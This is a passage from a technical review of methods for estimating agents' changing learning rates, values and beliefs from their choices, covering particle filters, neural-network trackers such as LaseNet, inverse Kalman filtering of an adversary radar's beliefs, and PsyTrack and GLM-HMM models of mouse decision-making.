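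Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, describes the opposite mistake, arguing that a learning rate that changes over time can look like confirmation bias. Studies of human choice often report this bias, in which people learn more from outcomes that favor their choice than from outcomes that count against it. A player who learns quickly at first and slowly later will settle on an option that wins early, and later losses will barely lower the player's estimate of its value. Researchers who fit a model with constant but separate learning rates for favorable and unfavorable outcomes can mistake this pattern for a bias.

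The exchange also shows how much the conclusion depends on which models are compared. Cecchi and Palminteri tested a model whose learning rate falls as 1/(t + 3), both in tasks with constant payoffs and in tasks where payoffs reverse. Godara replies that the formula suits only constant payoffs. By trial 97 the rate is 0.01, far too low to follow a reversal, so the model's poor fit in reversal tasks is not evidence against changing learning rates in general.

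### Values are easier to recover than settings

An observer may care more about the values than about the learning rate, and estimates of the values are more robust. Brovelli, Coquelin and Boussaoud (2007), in *Estimating the hidden learning representations*, held the learning rate and inverse temperature constant and used a particle filter to estimate only the values. Their simulated players added a little random noise to each value update, so even an observer who knew both settings could not have calculated the values exactly. To find the settings, the researchers ran the filter for nine combinations of three learning rates and three inverse temperatures, and picked the combination that made the session most probable.

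Each simulated session had 150 trials and three possible actions, one of which was rewarded. When the learning rate was 0.1 and the inverse temperature was 3, the procedure picked the right combination in 68 of 100 sessions. Guessing at random among the nine combinations would be right in about 11. The procedure identified the inverse temperature more often than the learning rate, and it did worst with learning rates in the middle of the range. More noise in the updates reduced its success rate to about 40 percent.

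The estimated values nevertheless followed the true ones fairly well, even in an example session where the estimated learning rate was off by a factor of two and the inverse temperature β was also wrong. This is probably because a wrong pair of settings is selected only if it predicts choices similar to those the true pair predicts, which requires similar differences in value once β has scaled them. The estimated values were furthest from the true ones early in learning.

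The procedure also had to choose between two learning rules, the delta rule and a rule that adds up the income from each action. It chose correctly in every session at the lowest noise level. The two rules diverge quickly because a running total keeps growing, while a delta-rule value levels off at the average reward. Rules that differ less, such as a delta rule with and without forgetting, would be harder to tell apart.

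Brovelli and colleagues criticized the earlier filter for producing large errors in the first 50 trials, which they attributed to letting both settings vary. Their own method was accurate sooner, but it assumes that the settings never change and needs the whole session to choose them. An observer who wants to detect a change in learning rate therefore has to accept larger early errors.

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) first estimates the sequence of values by solving a convex problem, which has no misleading local optima. It then recovers the settings, α and β, in a second step that is not convex and so lacks this guarantee. Researchers who only want the values, which according to the paper are often their main interest, can stop after the first step.

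More recent recovery tests, in which researchers simulate players with known settings and try to get the settings back, show how unreliable a fitted learning rate can be:

- *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulated learners whose actions were subject to random noise. For learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate. It depended mostly on how noisy the actions were. The bias in the estimates of the noise itself was negligible.
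- *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) simulated players who combined reward learning with a second influence on choice. The observer had 150 trials, knew the family of models and was even told the noise level. When reward learning had only a small weight in the choices, the estimates of that weight and of the learning rate could still be poor.

Good predictions don't guarantee accurate parameter estimates. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* compared two ways of fitting reinforcement learning models to data from people and animals. The two methods predicted behavior about equally well but gave different parameter estimates. The deep-learning method recovered known parameters better when data were scarce.

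### LaseNet: learning to track from simulated agents

All of these methods require calculating the probability of each choice under the model, which is impractical for some agents. Pan and colleagues give the example of a player who sees three colored arrows, each pointing left or right, and has to work out which color currently indicates the rewarded side. The observer sees which side the player chose but not which arrow the player followed. An exact calculation after T trials would have to sum over all 3ᵀ possible sequences of followed arrows.

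Their alternative, LaseNet, requires only a simulator. The researcher simulates thousands of agents with different settings and records each one's actions, rewards and hidden variables on every trial. A neural network then learns to predict the hidden variables from the actions and rewards. For continuous variables such as values, training minimizes the squared error. For discrete ones such as the followed arrow, it teaches the network to give the true option a high probability. Most of the tests used up to 9,000 simulated agents with 720 trials each, and training took at most half an hour on one graphics processor. The researcher can then apply the trained network to a real record without further fitting.

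LaseNet improves little on the usual likelihood methods where those work well. For a delta-rule player with four settings, its average error in the value of the chosen option was 0.041, compared with 0.042 for maximum likelihood. The gap was larger for a player with nine settings who alternates between an engaged state and choosing at random. LaseNet's error was 0.141, compared with 0.164 for maximum likelihood, which had trouble recovering so many settings. LaseNet avoids that source of error because it doesn't estimate the settings, but a researcher who wants the learning rate has to get it some other way.

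The differences were much larger against particle methods:

| Simulated task | Hidden quantity | LaseNet | Particle method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arrows | Value of the followed arrow (error) | 0.122 | 0.405 |
| Three arrows | Which arrow the player followed (accuracy) | 92.3% | 71.5% |
| Matching stimuli to actions | Change in belief between trials (error) | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Matching stimuli to actions | Which of 24 mappings the player used (accuracy) | 54.7% | 45% |

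The comparison method was a filter with 1,000 particles in the arrow task and SMC² with 51,200 particles in the matching task. Pan and colleagues gave both the true settings, which should have been an advantage.

But LaseNet is a smoother, so it could also use later trials, which the particle methods did not. No method that uses only past trials can have a lower average squared error than an exact filter with the true settings. LaseNet's lower error must then come from the later trials or from errors in the particle approximation, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A particle smoother would have been a fairer comparison.

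The method depends on the simulator. Pan and colleagues first varied the range of settings in the training data. A network trained on agents with evenly spread inverse temperatures generalized better to new distributions than one trained on a narrow range, with an average error of 0.044.

A simulator with the wrong structure does more damage. In one test, the network learned from simulated agents that switched among four attentive states, but the agents it was tested on had three, or the reverse. Its accuracy fell, as did that of the standard likelihood method with the wrong number of states. The network outputs a single best estimate without a measure of uncertainty, so users get no warning of the mismatch. If it has learned from delta-rule players, it will produce a plausible sequence of values even for an agent that has no value estimates.

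In an appendix, Pan and colleagues trained a version that also estimates its own uncertainty. It was less certain where its errors were larger, which is promising. But they tested this only with an unfamiliar range of inverse temperatures, and the version may not become less certain when the learning rule is unfamiliar. They recommend first checking which model fits the data, which again raises the problem of telling similar models apart.

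### Can a network follow a changing learning rate?

LaseNet outputs values, but similar networks can output a player's settings, α and β. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, trained a recurrent network on 2,000 simulated delta-rule players. On each trial, a player had a 0.5 percent chance of receiving a new α and β, with at most four changes per player and at least 100 trials between them. At each trial, the network uses only the record up to that point, so it can track a player live.

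This study ran the test that the 2003 paper lacked. Ger and colleagues simulated 30 new players, ten with constant settings, ten whose settings jumped and ten whose settings drifted. They compared the network with the 2003 particle filter and with a single maximum-likelihood fit per player. The network predicted choices best and had a significantly smaller error for β than either of the other methods. Its error for α was also the smallest, but not significantly so.

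The drifting players' learning rates may have been nearly impossible to track. If the description is taken literally, α, which should lie between 0 and 1, changed on each trial by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the total change has a standard deviation of 1, so a player could cross the whole range within a single block. An observer who needs dozens of choices to estimate a learning rate cannot follow one that changes this fast.

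The advantage for β also needs some caution. The test players' inverse temperatures were drawn from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 10 as those in the network's training data. The particle filter's starting guesses were centered at 1 or lower, far below the players' average of 5, so it had to correct them using the data. The filter also assumes gradual change, while a third of the players had settings that jumped. Ger and colleagues tried several step sizes for the filter and report that the others did worse. Better starting guesses and a transition model that allows jumps would have made the comparison more informative.

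They also applied the approach to 101 people, of whom 33 had bipolar disorder, 34 had depression and 34 were healthy. The model now included perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the reward. In the bipolar group, the trial-by-trial estimates of this tendency were lower on average and varied about twice as much as in the healthy group. The network predicted the choices of both patient groups better than a model with constant settings, but the difference was not significant for the healthy group.

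A third model casts doubt on the interpretation. A network trained directly on people's choices, with no learning rule built in, predicted them better than the network trained on simulated players (p < 0.0005). So these people's behavior had some structure that a delta rule with perseveration lacks, even when its settings can change. Some of the apparent change in the bipolar group could result from the model adjusting its estimates to fit that structure. The perseveration estimates also had a median correlation of 0.64 with how often a person had repeated choices in a ten-trial window. The estimates therefore follow behavior, as they should, but a simple running count of repeated choices would too.

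In a second dataset, Ger and colleagues selected 32 moments when someone had chosen the better option at least three times in a row, had just been rewarded, and then switched to the worse one. After the switch, the network's estimate of the setting that plays the role of β fell from 2.1 to 1.4 on average. They interpret this as a sign that the network is sensitive to changes in behavior. But any tracker that allows for change should lower its estimate after a surprising choice, and a player with a constant β sometimes makes such choices. Testing whether the network lowers its estimate too much would require examining simulated players with constant settings at the same kind of moment.

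Both kinds of network give one number per trial, so an observer can't easily tell a real change from an uncertain estimate. *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022) uses a two-level model, in which a theory describes how a person makes each decision and a random process changes the theory's settings over time. A network trained on simulations then outputs a probability distribution for the settings instead of a single number. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) uses this approach to estimate changing and constant settings together. Both papers apply it to diffusion models, which explain choices and response times by evidence building up to a threshold. Response times provide information about each trial that isn't in a record of left and right choices.

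### Newer evidence from people

*Human Strategy Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning Resembles Policy Gradient Ascent* again finds that models with changing settings predict people better than models with fixed ones, in four bandit tasks. It concludes that people continuously adapt their strategies. Better prediction has the same weakness as evidence here as it did for the monkeys, but the paper also finds that the estimated settings tended to move in directions that increased the expected reward. If the changes were only making up for a missing part of the model, there would be less reason to expect them to help the player. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a person who becomes more attentive would also show a rising β and earn more.

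When a flexible model learns from many people at once, differences between people can also look like change within a person. Katahira simulated 100 players with constant learning rates, half at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and trained one recurrent network on all of them. After about 20 trials with a player, the network's predictions had adapted to that player's rate, although its weights were fixed by then. Such a network will predict behavior better than a model that gives everyone the same learning rate, even if nobody's rate changes. A fair test of change within a person therefore has to compare the network with a model that has constant settings for each individual.

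A different task can make the learning rate much easier to see. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, people fished for crabs by choosing where to drop a cage. Five crabs then appeared around a hidden location, and the person could move the cage for the next attempt. There were six fishing spots, which differed in how fast it was best to learn at first. The position of the cage shows where the person expects the crabs to be, so the delta rule gives a learning rate for every single trial:

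αₜ = (next cage position − present cage position) / (average crab position − present cage position)

A person who moves the cage 3 centimeters toward crabs that were 10 centimeters away has a learning rate of 0.3 on that trial. This ratio is unreliable when the crabs appear close to the cage, because a small slip of the hand then changes it a lot.

The recovery test for this experiment covered three models: a constant learning rate, a decaying one, and a Kalman filter. For each model and environment, the researchers simulated 16 datasets of 50 people and correlated the 800 true settings with the 800 estimates. For the constant-rate model, the average rate in a dataset ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and individuals varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2.

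Pooling such different groups makes recovery look better than it is within any one group. If each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation would be 0.83 across all 800 people but only 0.71 within a group. A correlation also doesn't reveal errors that affect everyone equally, such as estimates that are all half the true value. And since each simulated dataset was fitted with the model that produced it, the test can't show how the decaying-rate model would fit a person whose learning rate never changed.

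## Tracking the beliefs of an agent that makes inferences itself

A bandit player's values are running averages of past rewards, but many agents infer a hidden state of the world from incomplete evidence, much as the observer does. A radar estimates an aircraft's position from noisy echoes, and a hungry animal guesses whether a closed box contains food. An observer who tracks such an agent is estimating the agent's own estimate. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, call the result "an experimenter's posterior over the agent's subjective posterior", where a posterior is a probability distribution updated with the evidence.

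Here s is the state of the world, o is what the agent observes of it, b is the agent's belief and a is its action. At each step the agent uses the new observation to update its previous belief, then acts on the updated belief. For the observer, b is the hidden state and a is the output. If the observer sees every o and the agent revises its belief by a fixed rule, the agent's settings determine b, just as the learning rate determines the player's Qs. Tracking is harder if the revisions are partly random or if the observer can't see o.

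### Beliefs that follow from the evidence

*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) works out the case with visible evidence and a fixed rule, for use in psychology experiments. It uses two models to describe a person. The perceptual model contains the person's assumptions about how the world produces what they see. Applying Bayes' rule to those assumptions and the stimuli gives a sequence of beliefs. The response model converts each belief into a response, given what the person wants to achieve. The researcher then looks for settings of both models that make the recorded responses probable.

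In *Observing the Observer (II)* (2010), the same team tried this on the reaction times of 19 people. On each trial, a person heard a tone and then classified a picture as a face or a house as fast as possible. The tone made one kind of picture more likely, by an amount that changed from block to block. People respond faster to a picture they expect, so their reaction times carry some information about their beliefs.

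The researchers compared two perceptual models. In the first, a person assumes that the link between tone and picture is fixed and gives each new trial less weight than the one before. In the second, the person assumes that the link can change and keeps discounting old trials. The data clearly favored the second model for 12 people and the first for one. Since the researchers had told everyone that the link would change, this is mainly a check that the method gives the expected answer. For the other six people, the reaction times did not clearly favor either model, even though this is a fairly coarse distinction.

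In tests on simulated people, the method also could not recover how firmly a person with the fixed-link model had held their initial belief, because that firmness affects only the first few trials. An observer who starts watching late will therefore probably learn little about what an agent initially believed.

Researchers can also easily confuse the agent's uncertainty with their own. Suppose a person's belief about some quantity has a standard deviation of 3, and the researcher knows the center of that belief only to within a standard deviation of 4. A single distribution that covers both has a standard deviation of 5, which makes the person look less certain than they are. Daunizeau and colleagues note that this inflation shrinks as the behavioral data become more precise.

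*Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* describes a later model of the same kind with several levels, where each level determines how fast the one below it changes. Its update formulas resemble the delta rule with a learning rate that varies from trial to trial. An agent with constant settings can have a changing learning rate because it is estimating how changeable its surroundings are.

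### An agent that plans on its beliefs

In the face-and-house task, responses did not affect what came next. Wu and colleagues studied a simulated animal that has to plan. Food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and the color of each box is an ambiguous hint about whether it holds food. Food adds 1 to the animal's reward, and resting adds a small amount. Opening a box subtracts 0.3, and each move between locations subtracts 0.2. The animal acts almost optimally given its assumptions, but some of these are wrong. For example, it assumes that food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per step, but the true probability is 0.15.

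The observer sees the colors, the rewards and the actions. Wu and colleagues divided the possible beliefs about each box into a limited number of levels, which turns the problem into a hidden Markov model with the belief as its state. They allowed a little random movement between neighboring levels. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the beliefs under the current settings and improving the settings given those beliefs.

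After 5,000 steps, the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The estimated settings were close, but their errors offset each other. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real one did, which should make it open boxes more often. It also had a higher penalty for opening a box, which should discourage it from opening them. In simulation, the fitted animal chose its actions about as often as the original and waited about as long between them, so an observer could predict the animal's behavior well while being somewhat wrong about both what it believed and what it wanted.

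### Why simulating the agent is not enough

Exact Bayesian inference often takes too much computation for a brain or a computer. Some psychologists propose that people approximate it by random sampling, for instance by holding one hypothesis at a time and occasionally switching to another. Two such learners can see the same evidence and end up with different beliefs, so even an observer who knows the evidence and all of a learner's parameters can't calculate what that learner believes.

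*Inverse stochastic learning* (Tomov, 2024) extends the approach of Wu and colleagues to these learners. It uses a bootstrap particle filter in which each particle is a simulated copy of the learner, with its own random changes of mind. The filter selects copies according to how well they predict the real learner's actions.

Suppose a learner is trying to find out which side, left or right, gives a reward. It chooses the side it believes in with probability 0.9, and after an unrewarded trial it changes its mind with probability 0.3. It believes in left, chooses left and gets nothing. If an observer simulates 1,000 copies of the learner, about 300 now believe in right. If the learner next chooses right, each of those 300 copies gets a weight of 0.9 and each of the other 700 gets 0.1, so the estimated probability that the learner believes in right rises from 0.3 to 0.79. If it chooses left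 again, the estimate falls to 0.05. Without using this choice, the observer would have to keep the estimate at 0.3, even though the learner has already either changed its mind or not.

Tomov tested the method on a simulated task of this kind, in which the rewarded side switched between blocks. The table shows how each estimate correlated with the learner's true belief:

| Estimate | Correlation with the true belief |
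|---|---|
| Average of simulated learners, ignoring the real one's choices | 0.53 |
| Particle filter | 0.66 |
| Smoother | 0.73 |

The average of the simulated learners had a correlation of 0.97 with the rewarded side. Averaging removes individual learners' random delays and mistakes, so the result is close to the state of the world. A neuroscientist who searched for brain activity matching this average would mostly find activity that follows the rewarded side, whatever the person believed.

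Filtering helps moderately. With only two possible beliefs, a particle filter comes close to the exact answer, so more computing power would add little to the 0.66. The remaining error arises because choices are noisy evidence and the agent can change its mind between them.

### A belief distorted by forgetting

In Tomov's example, the randomness is in how the learner revises its belief, but Zhu and colleagues put it in the agent's memory. Their simulated agent starts in a hallway, looks at an object in a room at the bottom of a maze, and then has to walk to the matching object at one of two ends of a T-junction. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being lost. The agent then infers what to believe from its remaining memories and acts on that belief.

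The resulting behavior looks irrational to anyone who assumes the agent has a perfect memory. An agent with θ = 0 takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right end. At θ = 0.4, it looks at the object extra times before it leaves. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check, and at θ = 1 it guesses without looking.

The observer wants to know both θ, which is constant, and the present belief, which changes. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, in which each candidate value of θ has its own set of possible memories. After each action, the filter does the following:

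1. Add the agent's latest observation to every possible memory, and delete each stored sighting of the object with probability θ.
2. Calculate what the agent would believe about the maze if it had that memory.
3. Look up how probable the observed action is for an agent with that belief and that θ, and multiply the memory's weight by this probability.
4. Multiply the weight of each θ by the average of these probabilities over its memories, then rescale all the weights.

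The filter has to go through each whole memory again at every step, because losing an old sighting changes what the agent should have concluded earlier. An ordinary filter could get the new belief from the previous one. The work per step is proportional to the product of the number of values of θ, the number of memories for each, the number of maze states and the time elapsed, so the total work grows with the square of the record's length. Exact inference takes far more computation. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it needs on the order of |S|ᵗ × t! operations at step t, where |S| is the number of maze states.

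The filter was tested on simulated agents with eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and five random seeds. From its level after the first step, the error in the estimated θ fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and by 95 percent within 78. After 100 steps it averaged 0.009. Halfway through one run, the filter's estimate was still split between 0.4 and 0.6, because agents with these values often act alike. When the agents chose their actions much more randomly, the error fell more slowly and stayed higher.

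This is impressive for so few actions, but the test was easy in several ways. The true θ was always one of the eleven candidates, and the observer knew how the maze works and saw everything the agent saw. The observer also knew that the agent's memory fails only by forgetting. If a real person confused one object with another, the filter could only fit those mistakes with some rate of forgetting. The researchers had also trained an optimal policy for each θ in advance, which is practical for eleven values of one setting but would soon require a lot of computation with several settings.

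Zhu and colleagues report errors only for θ, so the accuracy of the tracked belief remains untested. Some indirect evidence suggests that the tracked belief was useful. They trained an assistant that could use the filter's output to remind a simulated agent of something it had seen or tell it where to go. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It often used reminders for moderately forgetful agents, mostly near the end of an episode, just before the choice of turn. For agents with θ of 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct instructions. The researchers had programmed the agents to always believe a reminder.

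### Inverse filtering: when the observer cannot see the evidence

So far the observer has seen what the agent saw. But a drone trying to infer where an enemy radar believes it to be doesn't know what echoes, o, the radar received. The drone knows only its own location, s, and what the radar does, such as where it points its beam. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, call this problem *inverse filtering*.

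In the general solution, the observer considers every belief the agent might have held and every observation it might have received. Each combination leads to a new belief, which the observer weights by the probability of the observation given the true state and the probability of the action given the new belief.

If the agent's sensor has only a few possible readings, this calculation is exact, but the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. With three readings it triples at every step, reaching 59,049 after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues used a small system of this type in *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* (2019) to test a smoother for the agent's past beliefs. Over 1,000 simulated runs of six steps each, the smoother was more accurate on average than the inverse filter.

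### The linear Gaussian case

When everything is linear and Gaussian, the problem becomes much simpler. In one dimension, the state and the agent's observation of it are

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + wₜ₊₁

oₜ = C sₜ + vₜ

where the noise terms w and v have variances Q and R. The agent runs a Kalman filter with gain K, which updates the mean m of its belief:

mₜ₊₁ = A mₜ + Kₜ₊₁(oₜ₊₁ − C A mₜ)

The observer can't see oₜ₊₁, but knows that it equals C sₜ₊₁ + vₜ₊₁. Substituting this gives

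mₜ₊₁ = (1 − Kₜ₊₁C) A mₜ + Kₜ₊₁C sₜ₊₁ + Kₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁

aₜ = φₜ mₜ + εₜ

The second line is the action, where φ is a known factor and ε is noise with variance E. These two equations form a linear Gaussian state-space model with m as the hidden state. The gain and the variance of the agent's belief don't depend on what it observes, so the observer can calculate both in advance and has to estimate only m. An ordinary Kalman filter does this. Let μ be the observer's estimate of m and V its variance. Then, leaving out the time indices:

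1. Predict: μ_pred = (1 − KC)Aμ + KCs, and V_pred = (1 − KC)²A²V + K²R.
2. Compute the observer's gain, G = φV_pred / (φ²V_pred + E).
3. Update: μ becomes μ_pred + G(a − φμ_pred), and V becomes (1 − Gφ)V_pred.

Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy give the same model for states with several components. Their printed filter omits R from the noise variance and KCs from the predicted mean, but both terms follow from the substitution above.

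Suppose A, C, φ and R are all 1, and K and E are both 0.5. The drone is at a height of 10 and estimates that the radar's estimate of its height is 6, with a variance of 1. The radar's next reading should move its estimate halfway to 10, so the drone predicts 8, with a variance of 0.5. The beam then points at 7. The drone's gain is 0.5, so its new estimate is 7.5, with a variance of 0.25. The drone infers that the radar's reading was probably too low, without seeing the reading.

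The term K²R accounts for the drone not knowing the radar's readings. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the radar measures the height perfectly, and an observer who does so cuts V to a quarter or less at every step. After five steps, V is below 0.001 and the observer's gain is close to zero. From then on, the observer practically ignores the beam and is back to simulating the agent, with far too much confidence in the result.

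The observer can know the agent's estimate better than the agent knows the world. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy prove this for a simple case with a stationary target. After k readings with a noise variance of 1, the agent's estimate is their average, which has a variance of 1/k around the true position. Before seeing any actions, an observer who knows that position knows the estimate to within the same variance, and watching the agent's actions reduces that variance.

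Most real sensors and control rules are nonlinear. In *Inverse Particle Filter*, Singh, Chattopadhyay and Mishra (2024) give each particle a possible observation and a possible estimate. The filter draws the observation from the agent's sensor model at the true state, runs the agent's update on it and weights the particle by the action that follows. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result approaches the exact inverse filter as the number of particles grows.

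### What the observer must know about the agent

An inverse filter requires the observer to know how accurate the agent's sensor is, what the agent assumes about the world, how it updates its belief and how it turns that belief into action. Mattila and colleagues suggest that an observer can often work out how the agent acts on its belief by considering what would be rational for it. They call knowledge of the sensor a stronger assumption.

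The observer can try to estimate the sensor from the agent's actions, but this takes much more data than estimating it from the agent's own observations. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy calculated the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of C can have in examples of 1,000 steps. When C was 0.5, this minimum was 22 times as large for an estimate from the actions as for one from the observations. When C was 3, it was 73 times as large, which means a standard error of about 0.58 instead of 0.07. A good sensor is probably harder to estimate from actions because it always keeps the agent's own estimate close to the truth. At C = 3, the agent in this example moves about 95 percent of the way to what each reading implies, and doubling C would raise that only to about 99 percent.

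Mistakes about the agent's updating rule may do less harm. In simulations in *Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (2022) and by Singh and colleagues, inverse filters stayed reasonably accurate even when they were designed for a different filter from the one the agent used. But the filters in these tests are different approximations to the same Bayesian answer, so their estimates should usually be similar. The problem is harder when the agent is wrong about how the world changes. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy assume that the agent knows A, and point out that otherwise the observer would have to estimate the agent's estimate of it. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) develops filters that learn an unknown model while tracking the state, and either side can use them.

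Experiments on people also involve hidden evidence, because the researcher controls what appears on the screen but doesn't know exactly what the person perceives. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that most of the animal's uncertainty comes from the ambiguous colors, which the observer can see. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* instead treats the person's perceived position of a moving target as hidden from the researcher. It estimates the person's perceptual noise, how strongly they avoid effort, how much their movements vary and any mistaken assumptions they have about the task.

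Inverse filters usually also assume that the agent doesn't know it is being watched. A radar that knew could point its beam to mislead the drone, and the drone would then need a model of what the radar wants it to believe. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy note that this turns the problem into a game between the radar and the drone, which they leave to future work.

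## Tracking changes in strategy without assuming a learning rule

The trackers described so far all rely on a theory of how the agent learns or draws conclusions, such as the delta rule or Bayesian inference, and their estimates can be misleading when the theory leaves something out. An observer can instead describe only how the agent currently responds to what it sees, and let that description change over time. This requires assumptions about how fast and how suddenly behavior changes, but not about why it changes.

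Much of this work uses one experiment, in which the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, trains mice to report whether a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen. The mouse answers by turning a wheel and gets water if it is correct. The contrast of the patch varies, so some trials are easy and others are close to guesswork. A new mouse typically needs weeks to learn the task.

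### Gradual change: PsyTrack

Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, describe a mouse's strategy as a set of weights, one for each thing that might influence its choice. Their method is called PsyTrack. The inputs xₜ on trial t might be the contrast on the left, the contrast on the right, and a constant 1, whose weight captures a preference for one side regardless of the picture. The observation model is logistic regression:

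P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xₜ · wₜ))

Here xₜ · wₜ multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. In the transition model, each weight takes a random step after every trial:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₜ, where the step for weight k is normal with mean 0 and variance σₖ²

This model extends the random-walk model of mice in a maze from one hidden number to several weights. A mouse new to the task, with a side weight of 1 and contrast weights of 0, goes right on 73 percent of trials, whatever is on the screen. A trained mouse might have a side weight of 0, a right-contrast weight of 3 and a left-contrast weight of −3. It then goes right 95 percent of the time when a full-contrast patch is on the right and 5 percent when it is on the left.

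With K weights and T trials, there are K × T unknown numbers but only T binary choices, so the choices alone can't determine the weights. The step size σₖ makes the problem solvable by limiting how far a weight is likely to move between trials. If σₖ is zero, the weight never changes, and if σₖ is large, the estimated weight follows every chance run of choices. Roy and colleagues estimate the step sizes by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable, averaged over all the paths the weights could have taken. They then find the most probable path given those values. Each weight can also have a second step size for the gap between sessions, when a mouse may forget or consolidate what it learned.

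The results show that a mouse can change its strategy while its accuracy stays the same, a change that a learning curve based on accuracy would miss. One mouse performed at chance for its first nine sessions, but its left and right weights rose and fell together during that time as its preference shifted from one side to the other and back. In the tenth session the two weights began to separate, and by the sixteenth the mouse was over 80 percent correct on easy trials.

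In a second dataset, 19 rats had to compare the loudness of two sounds. Early in training, an example rat's choices depended mostly on the previous trial, which was irrelevant to the task. In one stretch of 500 trials, the rat went right on only 16 percent of the trials where right was correct and both its previous choice and the previous correct answer had been left. As the rat learned, the weights on the previous trial shrank and those on the sounds grew. Without inputs for the previous trial, the model could not reproduce the early dependence on that trial. So although PsyTrack needs no learning rule, the observer still has to guess which inputs matter.

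Neighboring points on an estimated path are highly correlated because the path is smoothed, so thousands of trials may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence about change. For this reason, *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, which applied PsyTrack to 94,871 trials, based its significance tests on one summary value per animal.

### How much of the change is learning?

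PsyTrack estimates how the weights move but doesn't explain the movement. In 2020, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, split each change into a part that a learning rule predicts and a part that is noise:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = vₜ + ηₜ

Their starting point for v is REINFORCE, a standard rule for training artificial agents. For weight k, it gives

vₖ = αₖ · r · ε · (1 − p) · xₖ

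where r is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, ε is 1 for a rightward choice and −1 for a leftward one, and p is the probability the mouse had of making the choice it made. A reward makes the same choice more likely next time, especially if the choice was improbable. After an unrewarded choice nothing changes. With a learning rate of 0.1 and p = 0.5, a rewarded rightward choice raises the side weight by 0.05.

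Here the observer does assume a learning rule, but the noise term lets the weights depart from it. If the rule is badly wrong, the estimated noise has to account for most of the change in the weights. Ashwood and colleagues calculated how much of each change lay in the direction the rule prescribed, using 6,000 trials from each of 13 mice. REINFORCE with a single learning rate accounted for 30 percent of the change on average. When they gave each weight its own learning rate and its own baseline βₖ, which they subtracted from the reward r, the rule accounted for 92 percent.

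That figure overstates the evidence that the model explains how mice learn. The model had two weights, so a change in a random direction would on average have half of its squared length along any given line, and the figure should be compared with something closer to 50 percent than to zero. The changes are also estimates, and each model produces its own, so the percentage describes how a model divides its own estimates between learning and noise. Ashwood and colleagues also compared the rules by how well they fitted the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. By this measure, the version with baselines did better for more of the mice, but the preferred rule varied considerably from mouse to mouse. In simulations, they found that the split between learning and noise is reliable only when the observer has chosen the right rule.

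Many of the fitted baselines were below zero or above one, which is strange for an animal trying to maximize reward. With a baseline of β = −0.5, an unrewarded choice has the effect of a reward of 0.5, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat its mistake. With β above 1, a reward makes the mouse less likely to repeat a correct choice. Ashwood and colleagues conclude that the mice's updates do not always go in the direction that increases expected reward.

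Habit may explain part of this. A negative baseline on the side weight makes the mouse more likely to repeat its last choice, whether or not it was rewarded. Wilson and Collins model this tendency with a choice kernel. Ashwood and colleagues list as a limitation that their model had no input for past choices, so the baseline could have absorbed the effect of those choices.

Researchers can also estimate the learning rule instead of choosing one. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) replaces the formula for v with a neural network trained on the choices of many mice. The network predicted the learning of new mice better than standard rules. The inferred updates were larger after a run of rewarded trials. REINFORCE cannot produce this pattern directly, because its update depends only on the current weights and the latest trial.

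### Abrupt change: one set of weights per state

Animals sometimes change suddenly. A mouse may respond accurately for a hundred trials, then ignore the screen and keep turning the wheel the same way for the next thirty. The *GLM-HMM* describes this kind of change with a hidden Markov model whose states each have their own logistic regression. (GLM stands for generalized linear model, the family that includes logistic regression.) If the mouse is in state k,

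P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xₜ · wₖ))

The weights wₖ and the probabilities of moving between states stay constant. In 2022, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues used this model to describe trained mice as switching among several strategies, including some in which the animal seemed unmotivated.

A more recent version lets events in the task influence the switches. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, studied 37 trained mice in a harder phase of the task. The patch appeared on one side in 80 percent of trials for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then mostly on the other side. The probability of moving from state i to state j was proportional to

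exp(Bᵢⱼ + uⱼ · xₜ)

where Bᵢⱼ is a baseline for that pair of states, xₜ here contains recent choices, stimuli and rewards, and uⱼ gives their influence on moves into state j.

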